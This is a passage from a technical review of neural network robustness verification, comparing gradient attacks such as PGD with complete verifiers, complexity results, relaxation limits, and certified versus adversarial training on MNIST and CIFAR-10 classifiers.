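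The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle again, and then splits on a = 0 and a = 1 where needed. The worked network has two such variables, so there are four combinations. One covers x ≥ 0, another covers x ≤ 0, and the other two are possible only at x = 0. The solver returns a minimum margin of exactly 0.5.

Stable units need no 0-or-1 variable, so tight bounds l and u can make the problem much easier before the search begins. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and use slower linear programming only for units whose sign is still uncertain. For a convolutional MNIST network trained for certification, at radius 0.1, the verifier took an average of 3.44 seconds to compute the bounds and 0.08 seconds to solve the problem, exploring about two nodes of the search tree per image. When they instead computed l and u over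 all valid images, not just those in the perturbation set, the solver explored about 650 nodes per image and its average time rose to 56 seconds.

### Why current tools attack first

None of the proof methods can certify a vulnerable input, however long they run. Trying a cheap attack first therefore saves time. Ladner and colleagues describe several competition tools that work this way:

- SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail.
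- NNV tests a fixed number of sampled inputs before it computes bounds, starting with coarse ones and moving to exact analysis where possible.
- Agate runs an attack and a bounding method in parallel.

In one of their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues likewise skip the verifier on images for which a 200-step PGD attack has already found a counterexample. This can save a lot of time. For CNN-7 at radius 2/255, a tool that only tried to prove robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, could spend about 300 hours on the 1,092 images with known counterexamples without resolving any of them.

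To see how the two searches differ, replace 1.5 in the worked margin with 0.9:

m(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The margin is now −0.1 at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is vulnerable. Software commonly sets the ReLU's derivative at 0 to 0, so gradient descent on the margin that starts at exactly x = 0 has a zero gradient and never moves. Standard PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point. From x = 0.3, for example, each step lowers the margin until the search reaches x = 1.

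Branch and bound finds the counterexample without needing a lucky starting point. For x between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.9 − x, which is lowest at x = 1. Running the network there gives a margin of −0.1, which confirms the counterexample. More generally, when a proof fails because a subproblem's bound is negative, the verifier can run the real network on the input where the bound is lowest to check for a counterexample.

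That input may not be a real counterexample. Before the split, the linear relaxation of this margin gives a bound of −0.1 for every x, including x = 0, where the true margin is 0.9, so the bound doesn't help locate a counterexample. Splitting brings the relaxation closer to the network, and the relaxation matches the network exactly once every ReLU's input has a fixed sign.

An exhaustive search can find counterexamples that a strong attack misses. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an "eight" that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search at the same radius of 0.1 found a version that the network classified as a "two".

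Verifiers that run an attack first are hard to compare with attacks, because many of their counterexamples may come from their own PGD run. Comparing such a verifier's total with that of a separate PGD attack is therefore partly a comparison of two attacks. Measuring what the bounding adds requires counting the counterexamples it finds after the initial attack has failed.

SobolBox, another competition tool, relies on search even when it reports that a property holds. It samples inputs, optimizes from the most promising ones and estimates the range of the outputs. If the estimated range contains no violation, it accepts the property. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are unsound, because the true range may be wider than the estimate.

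### Finding a counterexample and ruling one out

A counterexample is quick to check, but rounding can affect the result when the margin is very close to zero. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave full points for a counterexample that violated the property only within an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but did not count it as evidence against another tool's proof.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues proved this for a general set of network properties, and Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it remains true for adversarial attacks alone. Marro and Lombardi assume that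 every input fits in a fixed number of bits and that any two different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Ordinary image formats and floating-point numbers satisfy both conditions.

The proof relies on the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(v + w − 1) is 1 only when v and w are both 1, and 1 − v swaps true and false. Combining these operations gives a classifier whose answer is the truth value of any chosen formula. Suppose the starting input makes the formula false and the radius is large enough to reach every other combination of values. A counterexample is then a combination that makes the formula true, and finding one is a classic NP-complete problem. The full proof must also handle values between 0 and 1.

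Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short evidence that an input is not robust, but nobody knows of short evidence for every robust input. If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof format can provide short certificates for all robust inputs. A branch-and-bound proof, for example, has to cover every branch of the tree, and the number of branches can double with each further level of splitting.

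Ruling out a counterexample is no harder than deciding whether one exists, because a complete verifier answers both questions with the same worst-case running time. In practice, though, a search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, perhaps after a few steps.

Marro and Lombardi's main theorem concerns a different asymmetry, between attacking a network and training a robust one. An attacker has to determine whether some changed input alters the answer, while a defender has to determine whether some choice of weights keeps the answer the same for all the changed inputs. They prove that the defender's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input. Problems in this class could still be difficult for a computer that solved any NP problem instantly. The class is strictly harder than NP if, as is widely conjectured, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes,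 does not collapse.

The theorem includes a quick test of whether a network's weights are acceptable. Without a restriction on the weights, the problem would be trivial, because a network with all weights set to zero gives the same output for every input and is therefore perfectly robust.

The asymmetry can also favour the defender. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack defence leaves the network unchanged and runs an attack on each input as it arrives. It treats the network's answer as robust only if the attack finds no input within a chosen radius that changes the answer. If the attack is exact, meaning that it always finds a counterexample when there is one, no attacker limited to that radius can succeed. An attacker willing to make larger changes needs an input that the network misclassifies and whose whole neighbourhood gets the same wrong answer. Finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, while running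 the defence is NP-hard. However, the defender must run an exact search on every input, which is feasible only for small networks. A heuristic attack takes less computation but can miss a counterexample, so it gives only a partial guarantee.

### What worst-case results leave open

These theorems describe how hard the problem can become in the worst case as networks grow. Their proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. We can't use NP-completeness to predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network. The same worst-case hardness applies to finding counterexamples, yet PGD often finds them within seconds.

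Trained networks vary widely in how hard they are to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' solver needed only about two search nodes per image for an MNIST network trained for certification, although the theoretical maximum doubles with every unstable unit. In other cases, a verifier runs for an hour on a network with a few hundred units without reaching a verdict. The amount of work depends on factors that the complexity class doesn't account for, including the number of unstable units, the radius and the size of the true margin.

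Marro and Lombardi argue that their result still matters in practice, because similar gaps between complexity classes usually correspond to real differences in difficulty. They also point to the many defences that later attacks broke. That record is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence for it. Many of those defences appeared strong only because obfuscated gradients misled gradient attacks, which would have happened however hard robust training is. An average-case theorem would be more informative, but it would need assumptions about the data and the training, and such results exist only for special cases.

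### The convex relaxation barrier

Verifiers that relax each ReLU separately and never split face a different limit, which researchers have measured on trained networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large family of methods, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, can do no better than the best convex relaxation of each layer. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the tightest convex region for a ReLU is the triangle. Some verifiers instead work with the dual problem, maximizing a lower bound directly, but the paper proves that the best dual bound has the same limit.

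The margin with two cancelling units illustrates the barrier. At x = 0, the triangle for each unit allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The relaxation can set one unit's output to 0.5 and the other's to 0, although the real units always have equal outputs. No choice of slopes can rule this out, so the bound stops at −0.3. Tuning the slopes for l and u lets α-CROWN beat a linear program that uses looser values, but without splitting, it cannot beat one that already uses the best values the triangles allow.

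To find out how much this matters, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every hidden unit and then for the margin. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a fast method and of Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, which was limited to an hour per problem. The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, with error rates converted to accuracies.

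| Training and radius | Certified, fast relaxation | Certified, best triangle relaxation | Certified, mixed-integer | Upper bound, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Against PGD, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the network trained against PGD, the best triangle relaxation certified about 10 percentage points more images than the fast method but 27 points fewer than the mixed-integer verifier. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust, but no method in the family could certify them. For the network trained for certification, the shortfall was less than 3 points, so the barrier can be serious or minor for networks of the same size.

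Verifiers can get past the limit of relaxing each ReLU separately by relaxing several together, by using semidefinite programming, or by using branch and bound, which removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on 200 images, using an MNIST network trained against attacks and a radius of 0.3. CROWN, which relaxes each ReLU separately, certified 1.0% of the images in about 0.1 seconds each. A semidefinite method certified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs together, certified 44.5% and took 136 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound took 21 seconds per image and certified 70.5%, close to the upper bound of 76.5% from PGD.

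Splitting does not always close the gap in a practical amount of time. For a larger CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison, at radius 2/255, β-CROWN raised certified accuracy from CROWN's 21.5% to 46.5%. The upper bound was 65.0%, so 18.5% of the images remained undecided.

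## Controlled comparisons on the same networks and images

Running a complete verifier to the end on the images that survive an attack shows how many vulnerable images the attack missed. Most experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2023. Attacks and verifiers have both improved since then, so the older figures reflect how earlier tools performed.

### How close an attack comes to the smallest change

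In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They paired each of ten test images with its nine wrong labels. For each of the 90 pairs, Carlini and Wagner's attack searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce the wrong label. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' complete verifier, then looked for a closer counterexample, and a binary search located the smallest possible distance to within 0.001.

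With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's counterexamples had an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average reduction in distance per case was 11.6%. For a second network, trained on PGD counterexamples, Reluplex finished 81 cases, and the average reduction was again 11.6%.

In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. A small step from the original image towards the nearest counterexample was enough to make the attack converge on it, but random steps did not help much. The poor results also clustered, for example on the digit 9 in the second network, where the exact counterexamples were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's.

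The experiment also tested whether adversarial training, meaning training on an attack's counterexamples, makes a network more robust. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average smallest distance to a counterexample rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the defence works on their network against all future attacks, since no attack can find a counterexample closer than the proven minimum. However, the smallest distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%. The 35 cases come from at most ten images and exclude every case that timed out. In a later and larger study, Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved the distribution of critical radii in most cases.

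An attack that overshoots the smallest distance does not necessarily miss a vulnerable input. Let d be the true smallest distance for an input and d′ the distance that the attack achieves. At radius ε, the attack misses the input if

d ≤ ε < d′

If an attack always found counterexamples 12% farther away than the nearest one, then at ε = 0.1 it would miss only the inputs whose nearest counterexample is at a distance between about 0.089 and 0.1. The number of missed inputs therefore depends on how many fall in that range.

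### Counting the inputs that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues counted the vulnerable images that PGD missed. They ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on 11 networks, using the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and limiting the solver to 1,200 seconds per image. Nine of the networks were trained with certified methods, and the other two were trained against PGD.

In the table below, an error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the method found a counterexample. Attack accuracy is 100% minus this error. The earlier bound is the lowest upper bound on the error that any previous certification method had proved. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, where a vulnerable image is one that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample.

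| Network and training | ReLUs | Radius | PGD error | Verifier error | Earlier bound | Undecided | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 0 | 11% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 4.45% | 0.01% | 7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, against PGD | 4,804 | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | none | 3.00% | 3% |
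| MNIST, two hidden layers, against PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 0 | 12% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 500 | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 34.77% | 16.45% | 28% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 0 | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 0 | 21% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12% | 41.98% | 0.07% | 34% |
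| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 0 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 6,244 | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 53.59% | 0.36% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 78.52% | 0.31% | 18% |

On all 11 networks, the verifier found a counterexample for every image on which PGD had found one, and for some that PGD had missed. On five networks, it either certified or found a counterexample for every image. Of the images with no counterexample found, it certified at least 98% on nine networks, 97% on the convolutional network trained against PGD and 81% on the network with one hidden layer. This is the clearest evidence that a verifier can find more vulnerable inputs than an attack and still certify nearly all the rest.

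The result depends heavily on how the networks were trained. The residual network has more than 100,000 ReLUs, but on average only 1,906 were unstable. The one-hidden-layer network has 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, and it had the most undecided images. The two small convolutional MNIST networks at radius 0.1 have identical layers, but the average time per image was 3.5 seconds for the one with certified training and 136 seconds for the one trained against PGD. Even the two PGD-trained networks were trained with an extra penalty that pushed their weights towards zero.

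Sparse weights can make verification much easier. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the one-hidden-layer network to zero. The undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points and the verifier error rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%.

The verifier's results also depend on the optimization software. The figures in the table come from Gurobi, a commercial solver. With the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK, the verifier error for the small certified network at radius 0.1 was 4.30% and 3.50%, respectively. PGD's figure was 4.11%, so the verifier found fewer vulnerable images than the attack when it used GLPK.

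The rounding problem applies here too, because Szász and colleagues built their misleading networks from an MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had used to evaluate this verifier.

### Which counterexamples PGD misses

PGD finds a counterexample only if it starts at a point from which its gradient steps lead to one. When the nearest counterexample is far from the original image, such points probably make up less of the perturbation set. Tjeng and colleagues checked this on four small convolutional MNIST networks, trained for different radii, by grouping vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest counterexample. They ran PGD once on each image, from a random start.

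PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius. Networks trained for a larger radius were also harder to attack at the same distance. Both patterns fit the table, where PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images for the small certified network at radius 0.1 and 43% at 0.4. They also suggest that training a network so that its counterexamples lie just inside the test radius could make it look robust when it isn't.

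More restarts give PGD more chances to start from a point that leads to an adversarial example. A miss rate measured with one weak search is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would miss adversarial examples.

### Several attacks together

Marro and Lombardi repeated the distance comparison in 2023 on a much larger scale. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained three architectures in three ways, which gave 18 networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven searches on each image, including PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, and kept the closest counterexample. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Removing the images on which MIPVerify crashed left 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

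On average, the distances found by the attacks were 4.09% above the true minimum for MNIST and 2.21% above it for CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller than 1/255, or one brightness step, in 80% of MNIST cases and 98% of CIFAR-10 cases. A straight line relating the two distances explained more than 99% of the variation, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attacks' estimates where exact verification takes too long. The corrected distance is still an estimate and cannot certify an individual image.

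Extra computation barely improved the attacks. The full process, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. A lighter version of the seven attacks ran in about 8 hours on one desktop and overshot by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and a well-chosen set of three was almost as predictable as all seven.

The comparison excludes cases where MIPVerify could not establish the exact distance within its tolerances, an average of 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The attacks may have done worse on those cases.

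Incomplete verifiers can underestimate robustness by much more than attacks overestimate it. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers. Averaged over 100 images, the best bound was less than half the true distance, so a network robust at radius 0.1 might be certifiable only up to 0.05. On networks like these, a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack probably comes mostly from the verifier's loose bounds.

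### Branch and bound as an attack

Researchers can also use a verifier's search to look for counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced BaB-Attack for this purpose. It searches over combinations of signs for the ReLU inputs, rather than over pixel values as most attacks do.

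The method has two parts that run in parallel:

- **Working down the tree.** The program fixes the signs of eight more ReLUs at a time, which splits each subproblem into 256. Bound propagation discards those that cannot contain a counterexample. The program samples from the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and passes promising ones to a mixed-integer solver.
- **Working outwards from near misses.** PGD supplies altered images that almost change the network's answer. The program keeps the ReLU signs on which these images agree, frees the others and asks the solver for a lower margin.

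A verifier usually splits the subproblem with the worst bound and builds a wide, shallow search tree, whereas BaB-Attack can skip most branches to reach the bottom of its search tree quickly.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that had withstood AutoAttack and two forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then removed every image that α,β-CROWN could certify and called the rest "hard instances". They gave BaB-Attack and a mixed-integer attack based on the work of Tjeng and colleagues up to an hour for each remaining image. The counts below are out of 10,000 test images per network and leave out images that the network misclassifies.

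| Network | Radius | Certified | Broken by standard attacks | Hard | Broken by mixed-integer attack | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
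| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | – | – |

Networks G and H are the two CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues had tested, so comparing the results shows how much of PGD's earlier shortfall came from a weak attack. For G, the small convolutional network, the original PGD attack had broken 909 correctly classified images and the 2017 verifier 1,070. The 2022 attacks broke 1,071, and α,β-CROWN certified all the others, so the attacks missed no vulnerable images. For H, the residual network, the 2017 verifier had found 436 vulnerable images and left 31 undecided. The 2022 attacks broke 463, so at least 27 of those 31 images were vulnerable.

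Both networks came from certified training. Less is known about the other six. BaB-Attack broke 88 of their 3,200 hard instances. Depending on the network, these make up 0.06% to 1.4% of all the vulnerable images found by the standard attacks and BaB-Attack. If every hard instance were vulnerable, the standard attacks would have missed 3% to 31% of the vulnerable images. Most of the hard instances remain unsettled, so each network's true miss rate is known only to lie between its known misses and this upper limit.

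Networks E and G have the same layers and the same radius, but E has 914 hard instances and G has none, so network size does not explain the difference.

BaB-Attack was generally faster than the mixed-integer attack. On MNIST network B, its successful searches averaged 167 seconds, against 2,210 for the mixed-integer attack. Searching down the tree with guidance from the verifier's bounds broke only 6 images on that network. Adding a search around near misses from PGD's failed attempts raised this to 31, so BaB-Attack's success there depended partly on the starting points PGD provided. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang's slides on the method, reports that BaB-Attack has become part of α,β-CROWN.

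### Comparisons since 2025

*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) aims to speed up solver-based attacks by solving the verification problem on a pruned copy of the network, in which many weights are zero, to find inputs that the original misclassifies. This was faster than solving the original problem in most cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. It worked even when pruning had reduced the copy's accuracy almost to random guessing. However, a proof that the copy is robust would not certify the original.

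Verifiers have also certified more of the images on which attacks fail. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the constraints from each split to shrink the input region and tighten the bounds on individual units. It certified 76.0% of images on an MNIST network, up from 70.5% with β-CROWN in 2021, while the upper bound from attacks stayed at 76.5%. On the larger CIFAR-10 network from the 2021 comparison, certified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 51.5%, but the upper bound is still 65.0%, leaving 13.5% of the images undecided.

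Another way to get exact answers is to choose a perturbation set small enough to check completely. Dikmen (2026) did this in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* for a network with 3.3 million parameters whose units communicate through timed pulses. The inputs are recordings of spoken commands, converted into counts of events in 5-millisecond intervals. Each permitted change moves one count to a neighbouring interval. For 100 recordings this gives 725,070 altered inputs, and Dikmen ran the network on all of them.

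The network classified 84 of the recordings correctly. Of those, 71 were robust to every permitted change, and 13 had at least one altered version that the network misclassified. Random testing would have been misleading, because expected accuracy on a randomly chosen altered version was 84.54%, slightly higher than the 84.00% on the originals. Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful changes, so counterexamples were very rare for several of the others.

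Searches guided by the network's margin or by gradients missed some of these rare cases when limited to a fixed number of candidates. Finding all 13 vulnerable recordings in gradient order would have required testing 73% of the candidates for the correctly classified recordings. The gradient was therefore a poor guide to the rarest counterexamples in this discrete setting, but this may not hold for images, where an attack can change every pixel at once.

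### Why the design stops at small networks

An exact comparison needs a verifier that reaches a definite result for nearly every image. In their survey, first posted in 2020, Li and colleagues put the limit for networks without special training at about 10,000 units and six layers, the size of a small CIFAR-10 network. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still identifies exponential growth in running time as the obstacle for complete verifiers. Dikmen's enumeration doesn't use a solver but still faces this growth, since allowing two moves per recording would raise the average number of candidates from about 7,000 to tens of millions.

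Certified training makes these comparisons possible on larger networks, such as the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. But attacks may have different miss rates on networks trained to be easy to verify than on networks trained in other ways, where the verifier often leaves too many images undecided to ignore.

Carlini and colleagues argue that small-scale proofs are useful for judging defences used on large networks, because a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. That is a reason to test defences on small networks first, but a defence that passes there may still fail on a larger network, and the small-scale proof cannot give a miss rate for attacks on the larger network.

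## Networks trained for certification and networks trained against attacks

The share of images that a verifier can certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared pairs of classifiers with the same seven-layer architecture, CNN-7. One network in each pair was trained on counterexamples found by PGD, and the other with a loss that also rewards provable robustness. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, accuracy under attack was 73.26% for the PGD-trained network and 70.71% for the other. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the PGD-trained network and 64.4% for the other.

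### What each kind of training minimizes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. For each wrong class j, let mⱼ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss is small when the correct class is far ahead of all the others.

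To make a network robust, training should lower the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Computing that worst loss exactly is as hard as verification, so both kinds of training use a substitute. Adversarial training minimizes L_adv, the loss at a point that an attack has found. Certified training minimizes L_ver, which uses the same formula but puts a lower bound, valid on the whole perturbation set, in place of each mⱼ. An attack may miss the worst point and a verifier's bounds may be loose, so

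L_adv ≤ worst loss ≤ L_ver

The earlier one-input network has margin 1.5 − |x|, where x runs from −1 to 1. Its smallest margin is 0.5, which gives a worst loss of 0.47. An attack that reaches x = 1 finds this loss, but one that stays at x = 0 gives L_adv = 0.20. Interval bounds allow a margin as low as −0.5, so L_ver is 0.97.

Training can lower L_adv without making the network robust, by making the attack used in training fail. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a single-step attack keeps its accuracy under that attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to about zero. Certified training avoids this because a low L_ver guarantees a low worst-case loss. But L_ver can be high even for a robust network, and lowering it may then reduce accuracy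 without improving robustness.

Most certified training computes L_ver with interval bounds, even though these are very loose. Tighter relaxations usually produce worse networks. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to a less well-behaved loss. To keep training stable, researchers typically begin with the ordinary loss and then raise the radius gradually from zero.

### Mixed losses and smaller boxes

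The most successful recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. For CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. They plot L_ver values of around 10⁵ to 10⁶ for networks trained against attacks, so even a weight of 0.004 can matter.

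SABR, another method, computes interval bounds on only a small part of the perturbation set:

1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Move that point inwards until a box of radius τε around it fits inside the perturbation set, where τ is between 0 and 1.
3. Compute interval bounds over the small box and use them in the loss.

In the one-input network, suppose PGD reaches x = 1 and τ is 0.1. The centre of the box moves to 0.9, so the box runs from 0.8 to 1. Within this box, the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. The loss is 0.47, compared with 0.97 for the full interval.

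The mixed losses can be lower than the true worst loss, for example when SABR's small box doesn't contain the worst point. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the whole perturbation set after training.

Depth is a problem for all these methods because interval bounds widen with each layer. De Palma and colleagues tried MTL-IBP on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with a short training schedule and could not obtain meaningful certified accuracy from interval bounds. Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them, reached almost 20% at 8/255. Most research on certified training therefore uses shallower networks such as CNN-7.

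### Two gaps between attack and certified accuracy

The best networks trained against attacks are much larger. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 using AutoAttack, which combines four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. This avoids the rounding failure that Croce and Hein found in ordinary PGD.
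- **FAB** looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes.
- **Square** makes random changes to square patches and needs no gradients.

An image counts towards attack accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The leading network has 93.68% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 73.71% attack accuracy. It was trained on CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it in first place.

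RobustBench lowers the robust accuracy it lists for a network if a stronger attack succeeds. MeanSparse, the runner-up, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when attackers used a method designed for networks with non-differentiable steps. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also tried counterexamples transferred from the model it was based on. A stronger attack could also lower the leader's 73.71%.

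The table compares this leader with smaller CIFAR-10 networks. CC-Dist is De Palma's certified training method, and its figures are averages over six training runs. AD-CERT is from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). The networks trained against PGD are also De Palma's, and their certified accuracy was measured on 500 images.

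| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CNN-7 trained against PGD | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CNN-7 trained against PGD | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
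| RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |

The competition's CNN-7 has an even higher certified accuracy at 2/255, at 66.04%.

The gap between a network's attack accuracy and its certified accuracy is the share of inputs whose robustness is undecided. For AD-CERT, it is 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255. For the networks trained against PGD, it is about 72 and 42 points.

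At 8/255, the best network trained against attacks has an attack accuracy 37 points higher than that of AD-CERT, the best network trained for certification. Both figures come from attacks, so a weak verifier cannot explain the gap. Most of the gap disappears when the networks have the same architecture and neither uses extra images. De Palma's CNN-7 trained against PGD has an attack accuracy of 41.62%, about 5 points above AD-CERT's. The other 32 points come from differences such as network size, extra data and training procedure.

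RobustBench's ranking doesn't cover radius 2/255. The leader's accuracy under attack at that radius should be at least the 73.71% it has at 8/255, since any counterexample within 2/255 is also within 8/255.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images far more than adversarial training does. At 8/255, De Palma's certified network was 23 points less accurate on these images than the one trained against PGD. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by only 4.8 to 7.8 points, compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

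Certified training sometimes also gives higher accuracy under attack. On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT reached 94.64%, and a network trained against PGD reached 93.83%. De Palma and colleagues also found that pure interval training outperformed training against a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

The highest certified accuracy that De Palma lists at 8/255 without extra data is 40.39%, from a network called SortNet. Its architecture ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A perturbation of size ε can therefore reduce the margin by at most 2ε, so any margin above 2ε certifies the prediction. SortNet's certified accuracy is higher than the attack accuracy of both CC-Dist and AD-CERT, so it is more robust than either on the test set, and better verifiers for those two networks could not change that. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may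 have fundamental limitations at this radius.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Researchers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for certified accuracy, mainly through settings such as α and τ. Two methods' results may therefore differ only because of that choice. CTBench, a library and benchmark released in 2025, implemented the methods in one codebase and tuned each with a systematic search to make comparisons fairer. But it still reported only one setting per method, often one that favoured certified accuracy.

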